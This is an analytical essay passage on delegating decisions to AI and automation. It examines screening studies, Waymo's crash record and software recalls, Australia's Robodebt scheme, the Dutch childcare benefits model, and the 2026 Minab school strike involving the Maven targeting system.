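Such a large effect can coexist with a better result overall. Suppose that a reader working alone finds 71% of all cancers. With AI, the reader finds 39% of the cancers the software misses, as in the experiment, and 90% of those it flags, which is an invented figure. If the software flags 85% of cancers, the reader finds

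0.85 × 90% + 0.15 × 39% ≈ 82%

The software has to flag at least 63% of cancers for the human reading the mammogram to do better with it. Above that level, women as a group benefit, but a woman whose cancer the software misses would have had a better chance of having it found without the software.

People can mislead doctors too. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or from a human expert. However, a hospital may have many experts, who make different mistakes, but only one AI system.

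### Losing skill after using AI

Doctors who get used to AI may also do worse when they don't have it. In colonoscopies, software can highlight adenomas, growths in the bowel that may become cancerous. In a trial with 685 patients, doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients examined with such software and 40.4% of those examined without it.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors' unaided performance at four Polish clinics that had adopted this software. Sánchez recounts that 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI in the three months before its introduction, and in 22.4% in the three months after. The *International AI Safety Report* cites this result as a 6% drop in tumour detection, but the drop was six percentage points, or about a fifth of the doctors' original rate.

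The study was not randomised, so the doctors may not have lost any skill. The patients who had colonoscopies without AI after its introduction may have had fewer adenomas than the patients examined before AI was introduced. The study also does not show whether any loss of skill would last. Sánchez's search found no other direct evidence of this effect in medicine, but Bainbridge's account of automation would predict it.

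A clinic's doctors could lose skill and the clinic could still find more adenomas. If both sets of results applied to one clinic, AI would raise the adenoma detection rate by 14.4 percentage points when doctors used it and lower it by 6 when they didn't. The clinic's overall rate would rise if it used AI in more than about 30% of its colonoscopies. The loss of skill would matter most when the software failed or when a doctor worked at a hospital without it.

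### Waymo's crash record

A doctor still makes the final decision in both kinds of screening. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs taxis with nobody at the wheel, so its crash record tests delegation more directly.

The newest independent comparison with human drivers is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers. Waymo's taxis had driven about 50 million miles without a driver in four cities by the end of 2024. Their rate of crashes serious enough to report to the police was 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same areas and years, and their rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower.

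IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives Waymo a crash rate 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but Waymo had driven relatively little there.

The human baseline was hard to construct. People report only about half of their crashes to the police, but companies had to tell the government even about a car that scraped its underside entering a car park. The researchers therefore read descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated cars and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported. They kept 22% of the crashes, and only 64 of those involved a driverless Waymo.

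The result depends on those judgments, but the researchers would have had to wrongly exclude about 136 reportable Waymo crashes to cancel out the difference. Crashes that human drivers didn't report also make them look safer than they are, which biases the comparison against Waymo.

Waymo's own comparison with human drivers covered 271 million driverless miles by June 2026. Its taxis had 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, 82% fewer than the human benchmark of 3.77. Waymo had raised that benchmark to account for unreported crashes. Without this adjustment, the reduction would be about 74%. The taxis had about three crashes that caused serious injury or death, whereas human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. Waymo has an interest in these results, but it publishes the data so that others can check them.

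The average human driver is also a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk or half asleep. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for sober drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. There are no public figures for human taxi drivers either, though they would be the right comparison for someone who would otherwise take an ordinary taxi. Waymo's benchmark also leaves out freeways, and its main cities have little snow. There is good evidence that its taxis are safer than typical drivers on city streets in mild weather.

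### The death in Tempe

Companies first tested driverless technology with people at the wheel. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and an operator was supposed to watch and take over if necessary.

The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it couldn't predict her path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing the road outside marked crossings. When the software did register an imminent collision, it delayed braking for one second, a delay meant to avoid sudden stops after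 false alarms. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's original emergency braking while its own system was driving.

The investigators concluded that the probable cause was the operator looking at a phone instead of watching the road. They also found that Uber's inadequate safety culture had contributed. The company had assessed the risks poorly, supervised its operators badly, and done too little to stop them becoming complacent. A few months earlier it had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. The operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors decided not to charge Uber.

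Tempe's police concluded that an attentive driver would have avoided the crash. People driving ordinary cars also look at their phones, but this driver had much less reason to watch the road because the car was driving itself. A second operator or the Volvo's own automatic braking might have saved Herzberg, and Uber's decision to do without both was an institutional failure. But the software also failed in a way that a human driver wouldn't, because it lost track of where Herzberg was going after mistaking her for a cyclist.

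### The same fault in every taxi

Waymo's taxis have no operator who might stop paying attention, but they share software, so one fault can affect all of them. In August 2025 the company released an update that changed how its taxis predicted the behaviour of other road users. The taxis already had instructions not to hold up buses. After the update, some taxis that had stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights wrongly calculated that they were blocking it and drove past.

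*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the American road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), estimates that all 3,067 vehicles had the fault. The fault caused no collisions, and Waymo had updated every vehicle by 17 November. People also drive past stopped school buses, and Waymo considered how often they do so before deciding on a recall. But human drivers don't all develop the same new fault in the same month, as these vehicles did.

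The repair may not have worked. In November 2026 the regulator opened an inquiry because most of the incidents had happened after the repair, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Schools in Austin had recorded 19 violations, including one in which a taxi moved off while a pupil was crossing the road. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026).

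Two more faults led to recalls in 2026. In April an empty taxi detected floodwater too deep to cross but slowed down instead of stopping. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) estimates that all 3,791 vehicles had this fault. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled almost 4,000 taxis in June because their software did not recognise some closed ramps and construction zones on freeways.

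The freeway problem continued after the recall. California banned Waymo from its freeways on 11 November, after three of the company's taxis had entered the same construction closure near San Francisco. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that nobody was hurt there. Waymo then stopped driving on all US freeways, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. Waymo's safety comparison leaves out freeways, so its low crash rate did not reflect this fault.

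Shared software also lets a company correct every vehicle at once. The day one taxi drove into the flood, Waymo restricted its whole fleet from places and times with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. When a human driver gets stuck in a flood, other drivers mostly go on as before. But a faulty correction also reaches every vehicle, as may have happened with the school buses.

### Two fleets with the same expected harm

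A low average can hide the danger of a shared fault. In a hypothetical example, two fleets of 1,000 driverless taxis each injure an average of ten people a year, while human drivers covering the same distance would injure 50.

In the first fleet, each taxi independently has a 1% chance of injuring someone in any year. In the second, the taxis never make separate errors, but each year there is a 1% chance that a faulty update makes every taxi injure someone on the same day.

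| | Average injuries a year | Injuries in a typical year | Injuries in a 1-in-100 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 50 | About 50 | About 67 |
| Fleet with scattered errors | 10 | About 10 | About 18 |
| Fleet with a shared fault | 10 | 0 | 1,000 |

Both fleets are 80% safer than human drivers on average. But the fleet with the shared fault could injure more people in a day than human drivers would in a decade. The harm would probably be worse than if the same number of injuries were spread over time, because the city's hospitals could not treat 1,000 people as well if they all arrived at once.

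The fleet with the shared fault has about a 90% chance of injuring nobody in its first ten years, so a regulator who looked only at its record would probably prefer it as the safer one. To find the fault, someone would have to examine the software or test it in unusual conditions.

A company can reduce this danger by releasing each update to a few vehicles first. If an update goes to 20 taxis and a fault appears immediately, it injures 20 people instead of 1,000. This works less well for a fault that appears only in rare conditions, such as a flood, because the update may have reached every taxi before the first heavy rain.

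Real fleets have both kinds of error, and nothing in Waymo's record suggests a fault as severe as the hypothetical one. Its shared faults have mostly led to traffic violations, and its overall crash rate has stayed low. But a low crash rate is evidence about the software and conditions that produced it, and the August 2025 update introduced a new fault to a fleet that already had a good record.

### Why these results favour delegation

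Breast screening and driving have features that make it reasonable to give decisions to a machine once it has performed well. Both involve huge numbers of similar decisions, so researchers can measure the machine's error rate and compare it with the human one. The results also become known fairly soon, since a crash is obvious at once and most of the dangerous cancers that screening misses come to light within a few years.

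Most mistakes in these fields also harm only a few people, so it is acceptable to try AI on a limited scale, as the Swedish researchers did, and to withdraw it if the results are bad. California could ban Waymo from freeways after a few incidents because none had been a catastrophe.

Another advantage of screening is that a radiologist can check the machine's suggestion by looking at the place it marked, while a full diagnosis is harder to check. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 doctors worked through complex written cases. The median score was 76% for doctors who could use GPT-4, a language model from 2023, and 74% for those who could not. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Sánchez suggests that the doctors couldn't easily tell when to accept its answer, because checking a diagnosis takes about as much reasoning as making one. The trial didn't test that explanation, but if it is right, a better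 model might not help doctors much unless they also had a better way to decide when to trust it.

Frequent decisions help only if someone measures the results. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, software that warns of a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone had tested it independently. When researchers checked it against more than 38,000 hospital stays, it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they couldn't have worked out these rates themselves. The hospitals had the data to discover the problem, so this was an institutional failure as well as a technical one.

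### Why they do not carry over to war

A decision to start a nuclear war has almost none of these features. Governments face it rarely, one mistake could kill hundreds of millions of people, and nobody could repeat the decision to see how often it goes wrong.

A clean record provides little information about rare failures. If each attempt has a probability r of failing, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − r)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when r is about 3/n. After n successes and no failures, one can therefore be fairly confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

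The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so a company would need nearly 300 million miles without a death to show that its cars had a lower death rate. Waymo's fleet is large enough to cover that distance in a few years.

This kind of comparison isn't feasible for nuclear war. About 80 years without an accidental nuclear war show only that the yearly risk has probably been below about 4%. Showing that an automated launch system had less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of error per year would take about 30,000 years without a mistake. The system's software and rivals' weapons would change long before then.

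Supporters of military AI could answer that a rare decision depends on many frequent ones. A warning system classifies objects every day, and its operators can count how often it mistakes an aircraft or a reflection for a missile. Such tests might have exposed some of the Cold War faults, but they measure performance in peacetime. In Iraq, Patriot faced far more friendly aircraft than its designers had planned for. An enemy, unlike a tumour or a pedestrian, would also try to deceive the software.

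Human leaders have no measured error rate for starting nuclear wars either, so the lack of data doesn't prove that people are safer than machines. But without that data, nobody can justify delegation as Waymo can, by showing that the machine makes fewer mistakes. A government would have to rely on simulations and its understanding of how the system works. If it were wrong, it could not withdraw the system after the first few accidents, as California did with driverless taxis on its freeways.

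## Australia's automated welfare debts

Like breast-screening programmes, welfare agencies make many similar decisions and can measure how often they get them wrong. In 2014 Australia's Department of Human Services analysed a quick way of calculating how much benefit people had been overpaid. Just over 95% of the debts it produced differed from those staff had calculated by hand. The department adopted the method anyway, and between 2015 and 2019 used it to raise debts against hundreds of thousands of people in a scheme that became known as Robodebt.

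Robodebt's software did arithmetic that a clerk could do on paper. It didn't learn from data or make predictions, so the scheme is the strongest case for the view that machines mainly amplify institutional failure.

### How the scheme worked

A Royal Commission, a powerful form of public inquiry, investigated the scheme. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the commission's overview of how it worked. Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's records showed only what an employer paid someone over a longer period, often a year. The department's computer compared these totals with the income people had declared while on benefits. It found 866,857 possible overpayments for 2010 to 2013 alone.

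The department then asked people to explain the difference online. If someone didn't reply or couldn't explain it, the system divided the employer's total evenly among the fortnights in the period. It also averaged the total for people who confirmed it, without warning them that it would. The system treated the average as the person's real income, calculated the benefit due at that income, and issued a demand for anything paid above that amount. The department could also add a 10% penalty.

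A simplified example, with invented benefit rules, shows what goes wrong. Suppose the full benefit is A$550 a fortnight, and that it falls by 50 cents for every dollar someone earns above A$100. A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job, and claims the full benefit for the other 13. She has earned nothing while claiming, so she owes nothing. But the tax record shows A$26,000 for the year, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. At that income her benefit would have been

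550 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$100

The system concludes that she received A$450 too much in each of 13 fortnights and bills her for A$5,850, or A$6,435 with the penalty.

People with the same tax record could have very different debts. Each person in this table earned A$26,000 in the year and claimed the full benefit for 13 fortnights.

| What the person did | True debt | Debt by averaging |
|---|---|---|
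| Worked for half the year and claimed while out of work | A$0 | A$5,850 |
| Earned A$1,000 every fortnight and hid it while claiming | A$5,850 | A$5,850 |
| Worked for half the year and claimed during that half, hiding the wages | A$7,150 | A$5,850 |

Averaging gives the correct result only for the person with steady pay. It assigns the honest claimant a debt they don't owe and understates the worst offender's debt by A$1,300. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) notes that anyone who has worked a casual job knows a yearly average doesn't show what someone earned in a given fortnight.

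### How it differed from earlier practice

The department had compared tax and benefit records for years, but only to choose cases for staff to investigate. Staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year, picking those with the largest discrepancies and strongest signs of overpayment. An officer checked the file, contacted the person and, if that didn't settle the matter, required the employer to supply details. Staff seldom used averaging. When they did, they usually had the person's agreement and other evidence that the pay had been regular, according to a summary of the inquiry's findings released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

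Robodebt moved the burden of proof to the recipient. People had to account for earnings from up to five years earlier, although the department had told them on its website to keep payslips for only six months. Some of their employers had gone out of business. The department left its compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. Many former claimants had moved house and never saw a letter, so they first heard of their debt from a debt collector.

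The department had good reason to expect that the full scheme would calculate most debts by averaging, because about 60% of the people in its 2015 pilots did not respond. By late January 2017, the department had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, or about A$4,000 each, while Australia's Prime Minister has referred to more than 500,000 victims. One woman told Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026) that the scheme took A$11,500 from her bank account without warning. The Royal Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who died by suicide after being caught up in the scheme, and was confident there had been other such deaths.

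The scheme also lost money. The government had budgeted for savings of A$4.77 billion, but it saved an estimated A$406 million and spent A$971 million running the scheme and winding it up.

### Who knew, and why warnings failed

Human Services ran the scheme, while Social Services was responsible for benefits policy and law. In late 2014 lawyers at Social Services warned that averaging might not comply with the law. In February 2015 Scott Morrison, then the social services minister and later prime minister, was briefed that the plan would need new legislation. He approved further work on it. Eleven days later, a draft proposal for Cabinet said that no legislation was needed. Officials had removed any mention of averaging and added a false assurance that the department would assess income as before, although the plan had not changed.

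The Royal Commission concluded that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had set out to mislead Cabinet. It also found that the department's head had known the proposal was misleading and said nothing, and that Morrison had failed to ask the obvious question of why the legal advice had apparently changed.

Many people raised the alarm over the next four years:

| When | Warning | Response |
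|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Pilots showed that most people did not reply | The written briefing did not go to the department's head |
| 2016–17 | Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, reported problems with the calculations | The department's head did not engage with Taylor's concerns |
| 2017 | The consultants PwC drafted a critical report | The department never took delivery of it |
| 2017 | The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against government, asked for the legal advice | Social Services withheld the 2014 advice, then supplied it with a false explanation |
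| From 2017 | Tribunal members ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt | Human Services corrected those people's debts and went on averaging |
| August 2018 | An outside law firm advised that averaging was not permissible | Social Services left the advice in draft |
| March 2019 | Government lawyers advised that averaging could not establish the debt of a woman who had gone to court | Human Services recalculated her debt as nil to avoid a ruling |

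These warnings failed partly because the department treated each one as a separate problem. Someone who won at the tribunal stopped owing money, but the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so others with the same kind of debt couldn't learn about them. Managers also measured success by the number of reviews and the amount saved, as extracts in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* show. Lawyers and officials learned that their superiors didn't want bad news.

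Officials misled the Ombudsman, who reported in April 2017 that the system calculated debts accurately from the information available. The report did harm because ministers cited it as proof that the scheme was lawful whenever journalists, academics or the opposition said otherwise. An outside reviewer whom officials can deceive may be worse than none, because they can cite the reviewer's findings against every other critic.

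The scheme began to collapse in September 2019, when the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that averaged income could not prove a debt without further evidence. In November, the government announced that it would stop raising debts based on averaged income alone. The Federal Court then declared such a debt invalid in a case brought by Deanna Amato.

### Settlements and findings up to 2026

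The government eventually refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people. It also settled a class action in November 2020, under which it paid a further A$112 million in 2022, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. That settlement did not account for what the Royal Commission later uncovered, SBS News notes. The claimants' lawyers appealed in 2024, and on 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$475 million for about 125,000 people, an average of A$3,800 each. The government planned to exempt this money from tax and from the income tests for benefits, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

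The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) investigated six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it, and announced in March 2026 that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct (NACC, 2026). It found that Withnell had intentionally misled Social Services officials in 2015 and that Serena Wilson, a former deputy head of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017, according to independent MP Kate Chaney's statement *NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026). The NACC cleared the other four, including Morrison, and referred nobody for prosecution. It blamed the departments for Morrison's failure to realise that the advice was misleading, according to SBS News' *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*.

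Changes to the rules have come more slowly. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions, publication of the rules and algorithms behind them, and a body to audit them. The Australian Government accepted all of the inquiry's numbered recommendations, some only in principle. But according to an April opinion piece in The New Daily (2026), neither the framework nor the auditing body existed, and people who challenge some newer automated assessments can win only another assessment by the same system. In September a member of parliament proposed a bill that would require human oversight and a right of review (Wright, 2026, *No more Robodebt*).

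Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the structural causes of such schemes. As a tribunal member, Carney had ruled against averaging, but the department continued to use it.

### What automation changed

Much of the evidence fits the amplification view. Officials chose an unlawful rule and hid it, and more accurate software would have applied that rule just as unlawfully. Staff also applied it by hand. From July 2015, more than a year before the full online launch, they were raising averaged debts against people who didn't respond. In 2017 the department put a manual step back before each averaged debt, but this gave little protection because staff had to follow the same rule. Over the next three financial years, the department still used averaging for between 52% and 66% of debts.

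But the Royal Commission also blamed the technology. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the Commission's finding that automation, by removing the human element, "was a key factor in the harm it did".

The clearest change was in volume. At 20,000 files a year, staff would have needed about 43 years to review the first 866,857 discrepancies. The online system sent 20,000 notices a week. The government could have hired thousands of extra officers to do the same work, but the promised savings depended on not hiring them.

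Automation also made it cheap to accuse someone on weak evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that an officer's review costs A$500 and a typical real debt is A$2,000. A review pays for itself only if the person has at least a 25% chance of owing money. An automated letter that costs A$2 pays for itself even if the chance is one in 1,000. The other 999 people may each spend days looking for old payslips, but that time doesn't appear in the department's budget. The department also saved less than it seemed to, because it eventually had to hire large numbers of temporary staff to deal with the people it had contacted.

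Automation made a single wrong debt harder to spot, because the notices didn't explain the calculation and no officer had compared it with the file, but it made the problem with the whole scheme easier to see. Newspapers were reporting many wrong debts within about three months of the September 2016 launch, although staff had been raising such debts by hand for over a year. Even then, people had no way to make the department stop. Because the error was the same each time, the government could later find and cancel the affected debts together, without investigating hundreds of thousands of separate mistakes.

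### The official who might object

One argument against automation is that it removes officials who might refuse to apply an unlawful rule. The Australian Academy of the Humanities accepts that staff following the same procedures could have made the same miscalculations, but argues that they would have made them more slowly, perhaps giving people more opportunity to contest them.

A government that relies on people to make decisions needs many of them to cooperate. If 500 officers each had an independent 1% chance of making an effective objection, there would be a more than 99% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰) that at least one would. If the government uses software instead, it needs cooperation only from the people who design, approve and run it.

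Robodebt shows why that calculation is too hopeful. Officers objected, but to no effect, and the pressure that silenced one officer affected the others too. Most of those who raised debts by hand in 2015 and 2016 seem to have applied the rule. The calculation should use the chance that an objection changes something, which could be close to zero for every officer in a department that ignores its staff.

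The argument is stronger when it concerns what officers can do with a file. An officer who knows that a claimant was out of work from January can decline to raise the debt without persuading a manager or going to the press. A whistle-blower said the department did not let staff check the automated results against evidence it already held. Removing that discretion made it harder for officers to soften the unlawful rule in individual cases. A count of formal complaints would miss this loss, because officers who quietly get a case right have no reason to complain.

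Discretion doesn't always protect people, because it can also let prejudice in. Requiring officials to attach their legal advice to the Cabinet proposal, as the Royal Commission recommended, would have been more dependable. Ministers might then have rejected the scheme before anyone wrote the software. Better data would also have helped. Australian employers now report wages to the tax office each payday, which gives a computer much better evidence of what someone earned while claiming benefits.

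### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

A Dutch scandal from the same period did involve a model that learned from data. From about 2005 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and reclaimed their childcare benefits. It often demanded back a full year's benefits over a small mistake, such as a missing signature, which left some families owing tens of thousands of euros. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

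From 2013 the authority used a model trained on past applications to score new ones for the risk of error. Officials examined the highest-scoring cases by hand. The model treated non-Dutch nationality as a sign of risk, which the Dutch data protection authority found unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials received no explanation of why an application had scored highly.

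This too was mainly an institutional failure. The model influenced whom officials investigated, but people had made the rule that ruined those families. Until October 2019, the highest administrative court accepted the demands for full repayment, so the courts would have sided against an official who objected. Officials also found many victims without the model, by investigating everyone who used a particular childcare agency.

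The learned model used in the Netherlands made it harder to prove that something was wrong. An Australian with payslips and a calculator could show that an averaged debt was false, but a Dutch parent could not show that nationality had led to an investigation, because that required comparing many applicants' scores, which only the authority could see.

A model of this kind can also make past suspicion look like evidence. Suppose that 5% of each of two groups' applications contain errors, but officials have examined 20% of the first group's applications and 5% of the second's. They will have found errors in 1% of all the first group's applications and 0.25% of all the second's. A model that treats unexamined applications as correct will rate the first group as four times as risky and direct officials back to it. Prejudiced officials can make the same mistake without a computer, but they would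 find it harder to present their suspicion as a neutral score. The Dutch model therefore differed from Robodebt mainly in how it selected people and how hard its bias was to detect. Producing this bias did not require an intelligent model, and a published audit comparing error rates among randomly chosen applications could have exposed it.

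## The 2026 strike on a school in Minab and AI-assisted targeting

The American strike on a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The fault seems to have been in the data, because officers used modern targeting software with a record that was years out of date. In Robodebt, by contrast, the software applied a bad rule to mostly sound tax records. Both sides of the dispute about delegation can cite the strike. The Pentagon has not published its own review.

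### The strike and the number of dead

Missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh school on Saturday 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli air war against Iran. The school stood beside a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Other missiles struck naval targets nearby at the same time, according to Middle East Eye. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes the school as one of more than 30 for children of families close to the Guard or other state bodies. The pupils were civilians regardless of those ties. A UN fact-finding mission said most of the victims appeared to be girls aged seven to 12 (TimesLIVE, 2026).

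Reported death tolls differ. Iranian authorities have given totals from 155 to more than 175, according to Hudson's *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). Livingstone's *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) cites UN and Iranian officials who said at least 168 people died, more than 100 of them children under 12. Iran's ambassador to the UN said at least 175 died, according to The Independent's *Old intelligence and AI?* (2026). Bloomberg put the number of children killed at 123 or more. Most of these totals come from Iran, which is a party to the war, but none of these sources puts the death toll below 150.

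### A record that nobody corrected

American databases listed the whole compound as a military site, which it had once been. Livingstone cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, which found that a wall separating the school from the base appeared between 2013 and 2016. By 2018 the images showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings.

An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Staff reviewed the building several times over the years, but nobody updated the database.

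That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years late, and the GAO, Congress's auditor, warned about long-standing deficiencies in 2020. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which is responsible for the data, had given Iran's navy less attention than Iran's missiles, China or North Korea. Intelligence officers are supposed to check old records against recent imagery, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*.

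All of this could have gone wrong without AI. In May 1999 American bombers hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people because the CIA had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav arms agency. The databases that should have exposed the error still gave the embassy's old address. An intelligence officer had doubts about the target beforehand, but the strike went ahead.

### What the Maven Smart System does

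The American military planned the 2026 campaign with the Maven Smart System, decision-support software built by Palantir. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that the system grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 because drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. In 2024 Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed it data from 179 sources. Image-recognition models put yellow boxes around possible targets in satellite pictures and drone video. A user can select a target, compare the aircraft or missiles that could reach it, order the strike and watch the result on one screen.

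CSIS says Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as was possible before. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting team of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 Iraq war.

CSIS also thinks Maven can speed up decisions without making the analysis less careful. The best argument for this comes from Drew Cukor, the project's founding director, who said analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If software did all the gathering, the same staff could in principle study each target for about 33 times as long, or study about 33 times as many targets for as long as before. Commanders choose between the two, and in the first days of the war they seem to have preferred more targets.

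Reports conflict on what the language model did. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude, which was embedded in Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. American officials told The New York Times (2026) that Claude does not directly create targets but helps other software identify points of interest. The disagreement may partly be one of wording. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that commanders can ask the combined system for a list of targets such as radar stations or missile batteries, ranked by importance. A model that sorts existing records this way produces a list of targets without finding any new ones, and it passes on any mistakes in the records.

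Maven's image recognition also has a poor published record. According to Pentagon data from a 2024 report, cited by Air Force Times, it identified about 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in bad conditions. Those figures are old, and they measure object recognition, whereas the reported mistake in Minab was about what a building was for. Perfect recognition of vehicles and aircraft would not have corrected that mistake.

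### What investigators have reportedly found

On 11 March two people familiar with the matter told Reuters (2026) that outdated targeting data might have caused the strike. Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported that by the next day the Pentagon had opened a formal investigation, after a preliminary assessment that the missile was American. President Trump had initially suggested that Iran was to blame. According to Egypt Independent, members of Congress have said that an independent general submitted a first version of the report in April and that Central Command has held it since. In July lawmakers demanded its release, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*.

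In September, Bloomberg published the fullest account so far, citing officials involved in the review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) recounts the findings, but its headline overstates them. The officials described relying too much on AI as one of several failures that added up.

One failure was the outdated record, and another was a shortage of civilian-protection staff. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had ordered cuts of about 90% to these staff across the Pentagon, leaving fewer than 20. Central Command's team went from ten people to one. No civilian-protection official reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

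The AI-related failure came from the speed of the campaign. Staff used Maven to build and check target lists in minutes, which had once taken hours. Some at Central Command reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not flag the school. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike.

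An earlier CNN report is hard to reconcile with this. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform had repeatedly issued warnings that old intelligence needed checking, and that officials bypassed them for "expediency". Both accounts could be true if the warnings came from different software, or if they flagged many records as old without identifying this one as wrong. The difference matters because ignoring a warning is a human mistake, whereas staff who got no warning may have relied on a check that didn't exist.

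| Question | Answer so far | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Was the school separate from the base? | Yes, for about ten years | Satellite images |
| Did the campaign rely on Maven? | Yes | Public statements by Pentagon officials |
| Whose missile hit the school? | An American one | Unnamed officials, with no final public finding |
| Why was the site on the target list? | The record was out of date, and a 2019 note never reached the database | Unnamed officials |
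| Did civilian-protection staff review the site? | No | Unnamed officials |
| Did Maven select the site or rank it highly? | Unknown | Conflicting accounts |
| Did anyone check the intelligence before launch? | Unknown | No published record |

Commanders decide what to strike, and officers are supposed to review every target, so somebody probably approved this one. The American military checks the intelligence behind a target in a separate, optional process called target vetting. The Decoder reports that it remains unclear whether anyone used it here. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* adds that nobody knows whether anyone asked specialists to compare old and new satellite images. Without that comparison, a reviewer would have seen a military site in the record and had little reason to doubt it.

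The legal findings are also incomplete. In March, Human Rights Watch (2026) called for a war-crimes investigation, and the UN mission's own investigation was then at an early stage. Erfan reports that the UN has since said the strike probably meets the legal definition of a war crime. The laws of war require attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, whatever software they use, so a war-crime finding would not establish how much Maven contributed.

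### One target every 86 seconds

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but that rate doesn't show how long officers spent considering each target. A factory can finish a car every minute even though each car takes much longer to build, because hundreds are on the line at once.

If several people review different targets at the same time, the average time available for each is

number of reviewers × 86 seconds

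Twenty people working around the clock would have about 29 minutes per target, and 200 would have almost five hours. These figures leave out work done before the war began. Klare cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets hit by American forces in 38 days, or about 340 a day. The first day's pace was about three times that average, which suggests planners had a stock of targets ready.

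Planners can prepare a strike on a building years ahead because it doesn't move. This gives them more time, but their information can go out of date, since a barracks can become a school in those years. For a fixed target like the one in Minab, the time between someone's last look at it and the launch is therefore important.

Suppose that checking a target against new imagery takes half an hour, an invented figure, and that people work ten hours a day.

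| Targets to recheck | Total work | Ten people | One person |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 500 hours | 5 days | 50 days |
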